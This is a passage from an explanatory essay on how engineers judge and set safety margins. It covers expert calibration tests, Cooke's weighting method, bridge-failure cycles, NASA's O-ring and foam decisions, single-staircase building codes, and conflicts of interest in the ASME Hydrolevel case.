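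Fischhoff proposed dividing the work into two steps. First, a random sample of citizens would meet, like a jury, with enough time and help to understand the issues. They would set general rules about which benefits justify which risks, leaving out extreme attitudes and anything the law doesn't allow the agency to consider. Scientists and engineers would then estimate the risks and benefits of each technology and apply the rules. Fischhoff wanted to settle all the political and ethical questions in the first step, so that only technical work remained for the second.

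That is probably too simple, since, as found earlier, facts and values often can't be separated. Somebody has to choose which options and harms the citizens discuss, as the residents of Chester found. Experts can also make value judgments when they apply the rule. A panel that approved a 4-kilogram limit for vaginal births might never learn that doctors were ignoring a 10 percent error in the scans, unless its members could also question how doctors used the limit.

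## How accurate engineers' judgments are when tested

A court or regulator that relies on engineers' judgment needs to know how often that judgment is right. Researchers can test it by asking engineers in advance for a best estimate and a range that shows their uncertainty, then checking how close the estimate came to the true value and whether the range contained it. If an expert is well calibrated, about half of their 50 percent ranges and about nine in ten of their 90 percent ranges contain the true value. An expert whose ranges miss more often than that is overconfident.

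### An embankment north of Boston

In 1974 a team from MIT piled earth onto a highway embankment north of Boston until it collapsed. Seven recognized experts had predicted how much extra fill this would take. They could base their own calculations on geological data, test drilling results and measurements from earlier stages of filling. Each gave a best estimate, a range with an even chance of containing the answer, and a minimum and maximum.

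Mary-Ellen Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke published the results in 1976, and *The reliability of the geotechnical enterprise* (Christian 2007) describes them in detail. The embankment failed after 18.7 feet of extra fill. The experts' best estimates averaged 15.6 feet, about 17 percent too low. Christian considers this good, especially since failure depends on the embankment's total height, and the extra fill was only the last part of it. But none of the seven 50 percent ranges contained the true value, and only three of the seven ranges from minimum to maximum did. Many of the ranges from minimum to maximum were little or no wider than the 50 percent ranges. Hynes and Vanmarcke concluded that different engineers mean very different things by "minimum" and "maximum", and that the words are almost useless without a probability attached.

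If seven well-calibrated experts made independent predictions, the chance that all their 50 percent ranges would miss is

$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^7 = \tfrac{1}{128}$.

This overstates the evidence against the experts, because their predictions weren't independent. All seven studied the same clay with the same data, so a single shared mistake could have misled them all. If they had been certain to succeed or fail together, the chance of all seven missing would have been one in two. Some later accounts make the experts look worse than they were by calling the ranges 95 percent intervals. *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques* (Winkler, Hora and Baca, 1992) does this in its text, as does a slide in Texas A&M University's *27th Spencer J. Buchanan Lecture Booklet* (2021). The chance of seven independent 95 percent intervals all missing would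 be one in a billion.

Twenty-six members of the audience also made predictions, with much less time to work on them, and 16 of their 50 percent ranges contained the true value. Christian did not know why they did better than the experts. Perhaps long study makes people surer without making them more accurate. In 1973, Paul Slovic found that as people who predict horse races received more information about the horses, their confidence rose while their accuracy stayed about the same.

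### Contests to predict the strength of concrete

In 2015 University of Toronto researchers tested a strip of concrete slab 4 metres deep, about 20 metres long and weighing 48 tonnes to find out when it would fail in shear. In a shear failure, one part of a slab slides past another along a diagonal crack, and the structure can collapse with little or no warning. According to the university's *Shear brilliance*, the team invited about 350 research groups and engineers around the world to predict the slab's strength.

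The half of the slab without shear reinforcement failed at a load of 685 kilonewtons. *Shear behaviour of thick slabs* (Collins, Quach and Bentz, 2020) reports that half of the 66 entries gave predictions between 1.5 and 5.5 times too high. The American concrete code of 2014 predicted 2,615 kilonewtons, almost four times the actual strength, while the Canadian code predicted 675.

The American rule dated from the early 1960s and was based on tests of beams averaging 340 millimetres deep. Cracks open wider in a thick slab, so their rough faces grip each other less and the slab fails at a lower stress. The Toronto team also broke a beam 300 millimetres deep, of the same concrete, and it withstood 2.8 times as much stress as the slab. For the laboratory's beams of ordinary concrete up to 450 millimetres deep, the American rule was accurate to within about 20 percent. It became dangerous when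 engineers applied it to slabs far thicker than any beam in the original tests.

The Canadian rule accounts for depth. Michael Collins, one of the Toronto engineers, helped develop the theory behind it, so the team was in effect testing its own work. But the close prediction was probably not luck, because the measured strengths in 20 tests at the laboratory averaged 1.08 times the Canadian predictions, with little variation in that ratio. The American code has accounted for depth since 2019 and would now predict 394 kilonewtons for the slab, which is safe but very cautious.

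A similar contest at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2021 had 59 entrants and a beam 3.56 metres deep. The winning prediction for the half without shear reinforcement was within 2.7 percent of the actual failure load. Xu, Dönmez and colleagues (2023), in *What We Can and Cannot Learn from a Single Shear Test*, argue that this was luck. The organizers had told entrants the concrete's intended compressive strength, but not how easily it would crack. When Xu and colleagues modelled three realistic concretes with the same compressive strength, they got failure loads of 511, 673 and 884 kilonewtons.

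They put an entrant's chance of coming that close at about 0.9 percent, though it could be anywhere from 0.14 to 8.46 percent. If 59 people enter independently, each with a 0.9 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$1 - 0.991^{59} \approx 0.41$.

The winner's accuracy is therefore poor evidence of skill, and the spread of all the entries is more informative. Xu and colleagues favour a rival method of modelling cracks, which gives them a reason to play down the result, but they are right that a contest meant to compare theories should supply the missing measurements. The lack of measurements is less of an excuse for engineers in general, because the code doesn't require them and designers often have to work without them.

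Sometimes the right answer isn't clear. In a contest at TU Delft, which its organizers presented at a 2023 conference, one concrete beam began to separate at a joint and lost much of its strength, then carried a higher load before it was crushed. The organizers had to score the entries against both loads.

### The Space Shuttle estimates

Engineers can check a prediction about a slab by breaking it, but they can't check a spacecraft's failure rate that way. The physicist Richard Feynman came across this problem while investigating the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA had launched over some engineers' objections. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lower ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day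 for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, *Challenger* and *Columbia*, or about one in every 68 flights. If the true risk had been the engineers' 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of at least two losses would have been about 39 percent. At the managers' 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. The record practically rules out the managers' figure, but it can't show how accurate the engineers were, because two losses would not be very surprising at a true risk of 1 in 30 or 1 in 300 either. Feynman also collected the estimates after the *Challenger* accident, when it was easier to give a high figure for the risk.

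One of the better estimates came from a safety officer who counted 121 failures in almost 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for a mature rocket, and that special care might get the failure rate below 1 in 100. For the managers' estimate to be right, the Shuttle would have had to be thousands of times safer than earlier rockets.

### Why weather forecasters do better

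American weather forecasters have routinely given probabilities of rain since 1965. Winkler and colleagues describe an analysis of 17,514 of these forecasts in Chicago. The forecasts were almost perfectly calibrated: when forecasters gave a 30 percent chance of rain, it rained about 30 percent of the time. Forecasters have good data, make the same kind of prediction every day and soon find out whether they were right. Their employers also reward them for doing well.

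The table compares the forecasters' ranges for other quantities with those of engineers and space experts.

| Experts and task | Number of ranges | Should contain the true value | Did contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven experts, embankment | 7 | 50% | 0% |
| Audience, same embankment | 26 | 50% | 62% |
| Space experts, reliability of systems | 80 | 90% | 56% |
| Weather forecasters, highest and lowest temperatures | 432 | 50% | 54% |
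| Weather forecasters, average temperatures and five-day rainfall | 1,269 | 50% | 27% |

The weather forecasters in the last row knew the subject well but had been asked an unfamiliar kind of question. They did about as badly as laypeople do on almanac questions. So knowing a subject doesn't by itself make someone good at judging their own uncertainty about it.

Engineers have estimated some familiar quantities reasonably well. When researchers compared experts' estimates of average repair times at nuclear plants with the plants' records, 11 of the 12 estimates were within a factor of four of the recorded values. Nine of the 12 were too long, perhaps because the experts preferred to be cautious.

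### Where experience can be trusted

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for documenting errors in judgment, and Gary Klein, who had studied how experienced firefighters make good decisions quickly, spent several years working out where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people can develop reliable intuition only if the environment is regular enough for the available clues to indicate what will happen, and if they get enough practice and feedback to learn those clues. They also warned that a person's confidence is a poor sign that their intuition is reliable.

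Forecasting tomorrow's rain meets both conditions, because rain is predictable enough and forecasters have many chances to learn. The strength of a thick slab is also predictable, since a formula can do it quite well, but only 4 percent of the shear tests on record involved concrete more than a metre deep, so most entrants had little chance to learn from such slabs. Estimating how often a new spacecraft will fail is harder still, because the design keeps changing and there are few failures to learn from. The same engineer can have excellent judgment on one of these tasks and poor judgment on another.

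Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, similarly conclude that safety experts' judgment plausibly deserves special standing, "but only for well understood local causal mechanisms". They consider whether an expert might predict a major accident better than other people because of private information, a better understanding of the causes or unusual skill at forecasting in general. Private information and general forecasting skill help most when past data are a good guide to the future, and major accidents are usually too rare for that, which leaves the expert's understanding of causes.

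A mechanical engineer may be able to explain a local mechanism, such as exactly how a particular valve could stick and what would happen next. The engineer has much less of an advantage in estimating how often some unexpected combination of faults will destroy the whole plant. Direct evidence on such estimates is scarce. Rae and Alexander cite a review of eight studies that compared experts' risk estimates with lay people's, but none of the studies measured whether either group was accurate.

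Research on nuclear plants suggests that much of the difficulty is in working out how a system could fail. In a European exercise described by Winkler and colleagues, eight teams estimated the chance that a reactor's backup water supply would fail. The highest estimate was 25 times the lowest. This ratio rose to 36 after the teams compared their descriptions of the system, then fell to 9 when they all used the same fault tree. The estimates nearly matched when the teams also used the same data, though they could all still have been wrong.

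Gregory Baecher, the engineer who gave the lecture in the Texas A&M University booklet, advises never asking experts for the probability of a rare event. He would usually have them estimate the inputs to a model, such as the strength of a soil, and use the model to calculate the probability. This keeps experts closer to what they know, though someone still has to choose the model.

### Testing experts before using their answers

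If some experts are better calibrated than others, an analyst could test them first and give the better ones more weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed the best-known method. It is a form of expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for getting probabilities from experts and combining them.

1. The analyst writes test questions on the experts' subject, to which the analyst knows the answers and the experts don't.
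2. For each question, every expert gives three values, which the true answer should have a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below.
3. The three values divide the possible answers into four bands. Over many questions, the bands should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true answers. The analyst gives each expert a calibration score based on how closely the results match.
4. A second score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert can be well calibrated but too vague to be useful. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, and can give a weight of zero to anyone whose calibration is too poor.
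5. The experts answer the real question, and the analyst takes the weighted average of the probabilities they give.

Suppose there are $N$ test questions, $s_i$ is the share of true answers that land in band $i$, and $p_i$ is the share that should. The calibration score is

$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \geq 2N \sum_i s_i \ln \dfrac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$,

where $\chi^2_3$ is a standard statistical distribution. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would, through bad luck, do at least this badly.

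With 20 questions, a perfect result is 1, 9, 9 and 1 true answers in the four bands. An expert who gets 2, 8, 9 and 1 scores about 0.83. An overconfident expert who gets 5 in every band, so that half the answers fall outside the 90 percent ranges, scores about 0.00014. If their ranges are equally narrow, the first expert gets about 6,000 times the weight of the second, so the method can give little or no weight to most of a panel.

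Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 using 33 earlier studies. They calculated the weights from 80 percent of the test questions in each study and checked the combined answers against the rest. On a measure that rewards both good calibration and narrow ranges, Cooke's weights beat a simple average of the experts in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, Cooke's weights would win at least that many by chance only about once in a thousand times. But the advantage came from narrower ranges, and the simple average was somewhat better calibrated on the held-back questions.

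According to Rae and Alexander, Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe object that the test questions mostly measure skill at expressing uncertainty, so someone who knows little about the subject but is well calibrated could be given more weight than a more accurate expert. Cooke replies that the weights are supposed to reflect calibration, and that there is no reason to think good calibration on the test questions won't carry over to the real question.

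The weather forecasters' results give some reason to doubt this, because the same profession was excellent at one kind of forecast and poor at another. Cooke's method is probably most useful when the test questions closely resemble the real one, which is difficult to arrange for rare disasters. Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and Kok used the method in *Expert judgment-based reliability analysis of the Dutch flood defense system* to estimate how likely dikes along the Dutch Rhine are to fail, because engineers often suspect that the official models overstate the danger. Such dikes seldom fail, so there are few failures to check the estimates against.

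Rae and Alexander conclude that combining the judgments of several experts can improve them, but found no evidence that complicated methods, such as neural networks, work better than simple ones.

### Can a margin absorb the error?

A structure can still carry its expected load when engineers overestimate its strength, as long as the error is smaller than the safety factor. On the Boston embankment, with a safety factor of 1.5 on the extra fill, an expert could have predicted a capacity of 28 feet and still kept the fill within the 18.7 feet that the embankment could bear. The average estimate was too low, so adding that much fill would have been safe even without a safety factor.

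For the Toronto slab, however, a safety factor of 1.5 would have left no margin for the half of the entrants whose predictions were furthest off. Even a factor of 2, applied to the American code's prediction, would have allowed a load of about 1,300 kilonewtons on a slab that failed at 685.

Ordinary concrete beams are often stronger than the code's stated safety factors imply. Xu and colleagues explain that the code committee set its shear formula near the bottom of the range of test results, not at the average. They estimate that beams designed under the current code can bear between 1.7 and 8 times their design load before failing in shear. This margin protects designers well when a beam resembles the ones tested, but they could not rely on it for very thick slabs, where the old formula's error grew with depth. Some engineers allowed for the effect of depth before the American code did,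 including the designers of the Wilshire Grand Center, a 73-storey tower in Los Angeles with a foundation slab 5.4 metres thick.

So inaccurate predictions don't discredit safety margins in general. Overconfidence is more serious, particularly when engineers use their own ranges to set the margin. The space experts' 90 percent ranges contained the true value only 56 percent of the time. If their errors followed a bell curve centred on the right answer, the ranges should have been about twice as wide. In the earlier reliability-index example, an engineer who assumed half the true spread in strength would calculate a failure probability of 0.3 percent instead of 6 percent.

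A traditional safety factor gives some protection against overconfidence, because designers have to use it however sure they feel. Engineers who calculate failure probabilities from expert opinion lack that protection unless they widen the experts' ranges or keep a separate margin. Training reduces overconfidence, but not enough. In one set of experiments, business students gave ranges that should have contained the true answer 50 percent of the time. Feedback after the first ten questions raised the actual share from 34 to 44 percent. The share of answers beyond the students' extreme limits, which should have been close to zero, fell from 34 to 19 percent.

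## How safety margins become too thin or too thick

Overconfidence does more harm because experience mostly corrects engineers' errors in one direction. A collapse shows that a margin was too small, but a bridge that stays up may be twice as strong as necessary or only just strong enough. Years without a failure give engineers little reason to worry that a margin is too thin, and some temptation to save money by trimming it.

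Suppose engineers build 100 structures of one type, and both the strength and the load have a standard deviation of 10 percent of their average. The formula for the reliability index then gives these results as designers trim the safety factor:

| Safety factor | Chance that a given structure fails | Chance that at least one of 100 fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1 in 260,000 | 0.04% |
| 1.8 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5% |
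| 1.6 | 1 in 1,400 | 7% |
| 1.4 | 1 in 100 | 64% |

Each cut in the safety margin makes failure about 14 times as likely. But after two cuts there is still a 93 percent chance that all 100 structures are standing, and a designer could easily take that as proof that a third cut is safe.

Safety margins can stay too thick when engineers never trim them. If a factor of 1.8 would be enough, engineers who always use 2 won't find out, and their clients will keep paying for the extra material. Sometimes a shortage forces a trial of a lower factor, as it did when ASME tried one for boilers in wartime.

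### Bridge failures thirty years apart

The best-known evidence for complacency comes from bridges. In 1977 Paul Sibly, who had just written a doctoral thesis on predicting structural failures, and A. C. Walker, Sibly's supervisor, published a study of 143 accidents. They picked out a series of bridge failures in which the designers had used a well-established type of bridge and an accepted method. Brady's *The 30-year failure cycle* lists them:

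| Year | Bridge | Type | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, Britain | Cast-iron girders with wrought-iron ties | Girders buckled sideways |
| 1879 | Tay, Britain | Truss | Design allowed too little for wind |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Cantilever | Compressed parts buckled during construction |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, United States | Suspension | Deck oscillated in the wind |
| 1970 | Milford Haven, Britain, and West Gate, Australia | Steel box girder | Thin plates buckled during construction |

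Sibly and Walker thought the designers had met a new kind of behaviour without realizing it. The design method for a type of bridge leaves out an effect that hardly matters in the first, modest examples. Later designers forget why the method worked and where it stops working. They build longer and more slender bridges until someone has "simply extended the design method once too often" and the neglected effect has become the most important one.

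The Tacoma Narrows Bridge fits this account well. In the 19th century John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied suspension bridges that the wind had wrecked, and stiffened his decks with trusses and diagonal cables. This worked so well that by the 1900s designers had largely stopped thinking about wind, and they left out the diagonal cables as redundant. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge was 72 times as long as it was wide, more than twice the ratio of the George Washington Bridge, and its deck weighed less than a fifth as much per foot. Other suspension bridges had already moved alarmingly in the wind. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed within months of opening, in a wind of 42 miles per hour.

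A good record could also persuade the people responsible for checking a design. Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian who popularized Sibly and Walker's idea, described one case in American Scientist (2004). The government inspector who passed the Dee Bridge in 1846 disliked its type of ironwork, but virtually admitted approving it because so many similar bridges seemed to be working.

Engineers tend to overcorrect after a collapse. After the Tay Bridge collapsed, they replaced it with a much heavier one and built the massive Forth Bridge nearby. The Open University's *Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge failure* describes how designers then "gradually pared back their margins of safety". The same profession can therefore go from margins that are too thick to margins that are too thin within a few decades.

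The regular timing is much weaker evidence than it looks. The failures came 32, 28, 33 and 30 years apart, but Sibly and Walker had 143 accidents to choose from, and the series leaves out other deadly collapses, such as the one at Point Pleasant, West Virginia, in 1967. They offered the timing only as "a point for discussion".

The cycle has also done poorly as a forecast. According to the Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters*, Petroski predicted that a major cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables that run straight to a tower, would fail around 2000. None had by 2004. Petroski instead counted two new footbridges, in Paris and London, which authorities closed within days of opening because they swayed so badly, though neither collapsed. When a highway bridge in Minneapolis fell in 2007, he said in Discover's *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse* that the date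 "might still be in the range", but he later excluded the collapse because the cause was undersized connecting plates. The forecast is hard to prove wrong if a swaying footbridge counts as a failure and a collapse seven years late might count too.

The footbridges are better evidence of how margins become too thin. People push sideways as they walk, and on the new footbridges a slight sway made them fall into step to keep their balance, which increased the sway. The Paris bridge swayed on opening day even though engineers had tested it with 150 people dancing. Designers had ignored the sideways force because it hadn't caused trouble on earlier footbridges. The old American concrete rule went wrong on the Toronto slab for much the same reason.

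But complacency isn't the only explanation for the original failures. None of the Tay Bridge's spans was longer than engineers were used to, and the head of the inquiry called it badly designed, built and maintained. At Quebec, the consulting engineer in charge never visited the site. *Analysis of Structural Failures* (Blockley, 1977) assessed 23 major structural accidents and found that human errors of various kinds were the main causes. These cases also don't show how often designers extended a type of bridge beyond earlier designs without a disaster. Cable-stayed bridges may be an example, because engineers noticed their cables vibrating and fitted dampers. Petroski feared that the dampers had made engineers too confident, and still thought cable-stayed bridges were the most likely type to fail around 2030.

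### The O-rings and the foam

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how a safety margin shrank at NASA. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she introduced the term "normalization of deviance" for gradually accepting warning signs as normal because no disaster has yet followed.

The Space Shuttle's booster rockets consisted of segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The design did not allow for any damage to the rings, but on the second flight, in 1981, gas burned into one of them. Engineers ran tests and decided they understood the cause, and the next flights went well. When the damage happened again, they tried to fix the problem with heat-resistant putty. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that the fixes seemed to work because the Shuttle kept coming back. In 1985 a primary ring failed to seal at all,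 and gas damaged the backup ring behind it. NASA restricted further launches until the problem was solved, but then waived the restriction flight after flight.

Vaughan found that each time, engineers saw a sign of danger, formally acknowledged it, analysed it, formally accepted the risk and launched. But they compared the new damage with the damage they had accepted before, rather than with the original standard of no damage. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says that they "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

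NASA officials even claimed a safety factor of three for a damaged Shuttle O-ring, because gas had burned about a third of the way into it and tests suggested that it would hold until the burn was three times as deep. In his inquiry into the Shuttle's failure rate, Feynman objected that this misused the term. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the design has failed and the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

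On 27 January 1986, the evening before *Challenger* was due to launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, held a teleconference with NASA. The forecast was for a much colder morning than on any earlier launch, and the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints were slower to close a gap when cold. The engineers wanted to stay within their experience, so they recommended not launching below 53°F, the temperature of the rings on the coldest flight so far. NASA managers replied that the data didn't support such a limit, since rings had also been damaged on a warm day. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, and all seven people on board died.

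According to Geraghty, in *Normalisation of Deviance (Challenger)*, NASA's faith in the backup rings helped turn a firm limit of 53°F into a vague remark that lower temperatures were "in the direction of badness". The engineers also had stronger evidence than they presented. They concentrated on flights with damaged rings, which had occurred at both 53°F and 75°F, so temperature didn't seem to matter much. But NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 earlier flights. Seven of those flights had damage at this kind of joint, including all four of the coldest. If temperature made no difference, the chance of that would be

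$\dbinom{7}{4} \Big/ \dbinom{23}{4} = \dfrac{35}{8855} \approx \dfrac{1}{253}$.

The flights without damage were part of the evidence, and leaving them out hid the pattern.

Vaughan argued that engineers and managers sincerely believed that it was safe to fly, and made "an incremental descent into poor judgment", in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Many people instead blamed managers for knowingly gambling with the crew's lives. Vaughan's *System Effects* adds that the Shuttle was still experimental and had problems with many parts on every mission, so a damaged ring didn't stand out as it does in hindsight.

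This account convincingly explains how competent people could reach a terrible decision. It is less useful for spotting the next such decision, because engineers investigate and then accept many oddities, usually rightly. The clearest difference from good practice is that NASA's engineers kept revising their limits after they had seen the damage, whereas engineers using Peck's observational method set theirs in advance.

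On 1 February 2003 a second Shuttle, *Columbia*, broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing another crew of seven. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and made a hole in the wing. The accident board found that the Shuttle might have lost foam on every mission, and that foam had come off the same part of the tank on about a tenth of the flights with usable pictures. As with the O-rings, NASA had come to accept something the design had ruled out. The board found it hard to understand how NASA could have missed such a similar trend. Vaughan worked on the board's report, so the report's use of her theory isn't independent support for it. But the long record of foam strikes is good evidence that the first accident wasn't just the result of a bad decision made in one evening.

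### The second staircase

Excess caution is harder to illustrate because it causes no visible failures. A possible example is the rule, common in American and Canadian building codes, that apartment buildings of more than three storeys must have two staircases.

The American rule requiring a second staircase goes back to a fire in Manhattan in 1860. The fire started in a basement bakery and spread up the building's only staircase, which was unprotected wood. The firefighters' ladders couldn't reach past the fourth floor, and ten people died. That year New York began requiring a second way out, at first usually an iron fire escape. European cities mostly dealt with fire by banning flammable materials. Over the following century, American codes replaced the fire escape with a full second staircase, and they kept that requirement after adding sprinklers, fire-resistant walls and self-closing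 doors.

The Pew Charitable Trusts, a research and policy organization, and the Center for Building in North America, which works on building codes, collected this history in Pew's *Small Single-Stairway Apartment Buildings Have Strong Safety Record* (2025). They also estimated that in a small six-storey building, the second staircase adds 6 to 13 percent to construction costs and, with its corridor, takes up about 7 percent of the floor area. On a narrow city lot, this can be enough to stop anyone from building. People who would have lived there may then stay in older homes that are more likely to burn, but nobody would trace a death in one of those homes to the staircase rule.

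New York City has long allowed single-stair buildings of up to six storeys with small floors. The researchers found that two fires killed three people in 4,440 modern single-stair buildings of four to six storeys between November 2012 and March 2024, while fires in all other housing in the city killed 465. The annual death rate was 4.9 per million residents in the single-stair buildings and 4.5 in other housing. In both fatal single-stair fires, the flames and smoke seem to have stayed out of the staircase, so a second staircase would probably not have saved anyone.

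Three deaths are too few to establish much. If the single-stair buildings were twice as dangerous as other housing, and deaths were independent, the chance of seeing three or fewer would be about 19 percent. A bigger problem is that most of the city's other housing is older and much of it has no sprinklers, whereas the rule requires new buildings to have two staircases. *Fire Safety By Building Type and Single Stair* (Rodnyansky, 2025) gives a national death rate in 2023 of 1.2 per million in new apartments, against 7.6 or 7.7 in single-family houses and older apartments. The rate for new apartments isn't directly comparable with the New York results, but it means that modern single-stair buildings could match the city's average and still be more dangerous than modern buildings with two staircases. Pew's conclusion that single-stair buildings perform at least as well as two-stair buildings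 goes further than its New York data support.

Fire services object that residents may have to come down the only staircase while firefighters drag hoses up it, and that opening doors for the hoses lets in smoke. *Single exits, multiple tragedies* (2025), from the IAFF, the main North American firefighters' union, describes five fatal fires. The worst killed 13 people in the Bronx in 2017, after a family fled a kitchen fire and left their apartment door open, and the stairwell acted like a chimney. The cases show what can happen when other protections are missing or fail, but they don't show that new single-stair buildings are dangerous, because the union doesn't describe any of the five as a modern building with sprinklers.

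Minnesota's legislature commissioned a study of that problem. Baldassarra, Ozog and colleagues (2025), in *Minnesota Single-Exit Stairway Apartment Building Study*, used an event tree to compare buildings with one and two staircases. The number of staircases made a difference only if the sprinklers failed to control the fire, the door of the burning apartment was open, and the staircase door on that floor was open too. In Minnesota's fire records, sprinklers failed to release water about 12 percent of the time. If each door were open in one fire in five, and all three failures were independent, the only staircase would fill with smoke in

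$0.12 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 \approx 0.005$,

or one fire in 200. But the failures may not be independent, because residents running from a fire that the sprinklers haven't stopped may leave doors open behind them, and firefighters then open the staircase door. The study left out how individual residents and fire crews behave, which is what the fire services are most worried about.

The study also found cheaper alternatives to a second staircase. Adding smoke detectors in shared areas, or raising the reliability of the sprinklers from 88 to 96 percent, would make the smaller of two eight-storey single-stair designs at least as safe as the four-storey single-stair building that Minnesota already allowed. Baldassarra and colleagues left policymakers to decide what level of risk would be acceptable.

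Colorado, Montana, Tennessee and Texas are among the states that have loosened the two-staircase rule for apartment buildings since 2024, according to Newser's *2-Staircase Apartment Complexes Are Slowly Vanishing*. The Maryland Department of Labor's *Building Code Requirements for Single–Staircase Buildings Study* (2026) counts more than three dozen states, provinces and cities that have studied or made such changes since 2023, and recommends that Maryland write rules for single-staircase buildings of up to six storeys. Chicago has considered allowing them up to five storeys, over the objections of its firefighters' union, according to Firehouse's *Chicago Fire Union Raises Concerns Over Single-Stairwell Buildings* (2026).

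The International Building Code, the model for most American codes, is moving more slowly. The first proposal for its 2027 edition would have raised the limit from three storeys to six. After strong opposition, a working group settled on four, with at most four apartments and 4,000 square feet per floor. In *Floor Modification E24-24-SHAPIRO-MC1*, Shapiro defended the compromise mainly by citing another national code that had allowed four storeys for about 30 years with fewer protections. The new rule adds smoke detectors in shared areas and bans electrical sockets in the staircase to prevent e-bike charging there. Government officials backed it by 86 votes to 34 in April 2026 (Maser 2026, *Middle Housing*), and it also passed a preliminary online vote. In July the code's publisher confirmed the results for the whole 2027 edition.

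The old rule was probably too strict for small buildings with working sprinklers, but some of the arguments for changing it resemble those that misled bridge designers. New York's single-stair buildings mostly have floors of no more than 2,000 square feet, and the city requires largely noncombustible construction, so their record doesn't fully apply to larger buildings with wooden frames. FireRescue1's *States weigh housing cost cuts against fire safety concerns* (2026) reports that states are also easing electrical and fire-code rules to make housing cheaper, and experience with relaxing one protection is a poor guide to the effects of relaxing several.

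### Noticing either error sooner

Near misses are the best early warning that a margin is too thin, because they are much more common than disasters. Burned O-rings and swaying decks were such warnings. Death counts alone can hide a thin margin. From 2001 to 2008, people in Dutch single-stair blocks, typically three to five storeys high, died in fires about as often as people in the average home, but they were injured more often and fire crews had to rescue them more often. The residents were depending on the fire brigade to make up for a thinner margin. Engineers calculated that fitting self-closing apartment doors would cut the risk of needing rescue by up to 76 percent.

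A lack of near misses is also some evidence that a margin is too thick, if people would have reported any that occurred. The New York study covered only fatal fires. If the city also recorded every fire in which smoke made a staircase unusable, it could learn more in a few years than it has from three deaths in eleven years.

Comparing measured loads with the loads designers assumed can show that a safety margin is too thin or too thick, but this helps only if engineers think the measurements apply to what they are building. In 1987, the crowd of pedestrians at the Golden Gate Bridge's 50th anniversary put the heaviest load in its history on the bridge and made it sway sideways. Footbridge designers treated this as an oddity of highway bridges.

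The most direct way to find out how much spare strength something has is to test it until it breaks. This works well for beams but badly for anything too large or expensive to destroy, though engineers can often test the part that matters. In the Netherlands, researchers set fire to sofas in a building with no sprinklers and a long corridor, the usual layout when there are two staircases. Once someone opened the door of the burning room, smoke filled the corridor within seconds. A second staircase therefore protects residents less than it appears to if they have to walk down a smoky corridor to reach it.

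Comparing places with different rules is probably the best way to find a margin that is too thick, because one place has already tried the thinner margin. But places also differ in ways other than their rules. The Netherlands has less than a third of the American rate of fire deaths, but it also builds with less wood, so its experience may not apply to the United States. And if every state adopts the same model code, there are no differences in rules to compare. NASA could not make this kind of comparison for the Shuttle, because no other agency was flying one with a different joint.

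States are adopting different limits on single-stair buildings, which gives them an unusually good chance to learn. They could all record rescues, sprinkler failures and smoke-filled staircases in the same way, and compare new single-stair buildings with new two-stair buildings of similar size. They could also decide in advance, as Peck's method requires, how many of these incidents would lead them to tighten their limits again.

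## Whether professional standards serve the profession's interests

A safety margin can also be wrong because the people who set it benefit from the error. A lax standard saves manufacturers money, and a strict one can keep a competitor off the market.

Money is the most obvious cause of bias. An engineer who works for a manufacturer and sits on a code committee may vote for whatever helps the manufacturer. Loyalty can have the same effect, for example when experts are lenient with a colleague who made a mistake or a client they have known for years. Engineers from the same industry may also share an outlook that favours it without feeling biased. They may blame an accident on careless users when an outsider would blame the design. Requiring committee members to declare their employers and shareholdings makes financial interests easier to spot, but it does little about loyalty and nothing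 about an outlook that the whole committee shares.

### Two standards that kept competitors out

A heating boiler can explode if its water runs low. In the 1960s ASME's code required a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls to the lowest visible part of a glass gauge. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades when a small company, Hydrolevel, began selling one with a time delay. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won over an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas. The US Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) describes what McDonnell & Miller did next.

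John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and other company officials met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin. James and Hardin then helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. Another company executive signed the letter. ASME's staff routinely passed such letters to the subcommittee's chairman, who could reply without consulting the other members if he called the reply unofficial. Hardin therefore answered the letter himself, and an ASME employee signed his answer without checking it.

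The reply warned that the water might fall to a dangerous level during the delay, but that depends on how high the device is mounted. If the water falls 2 centimetres a minute and the delay lasts 30 seconds, a device mounted at least 1 centimetre above the dangerous level will cut off the fuel in time. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen nevertheless used the reply to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

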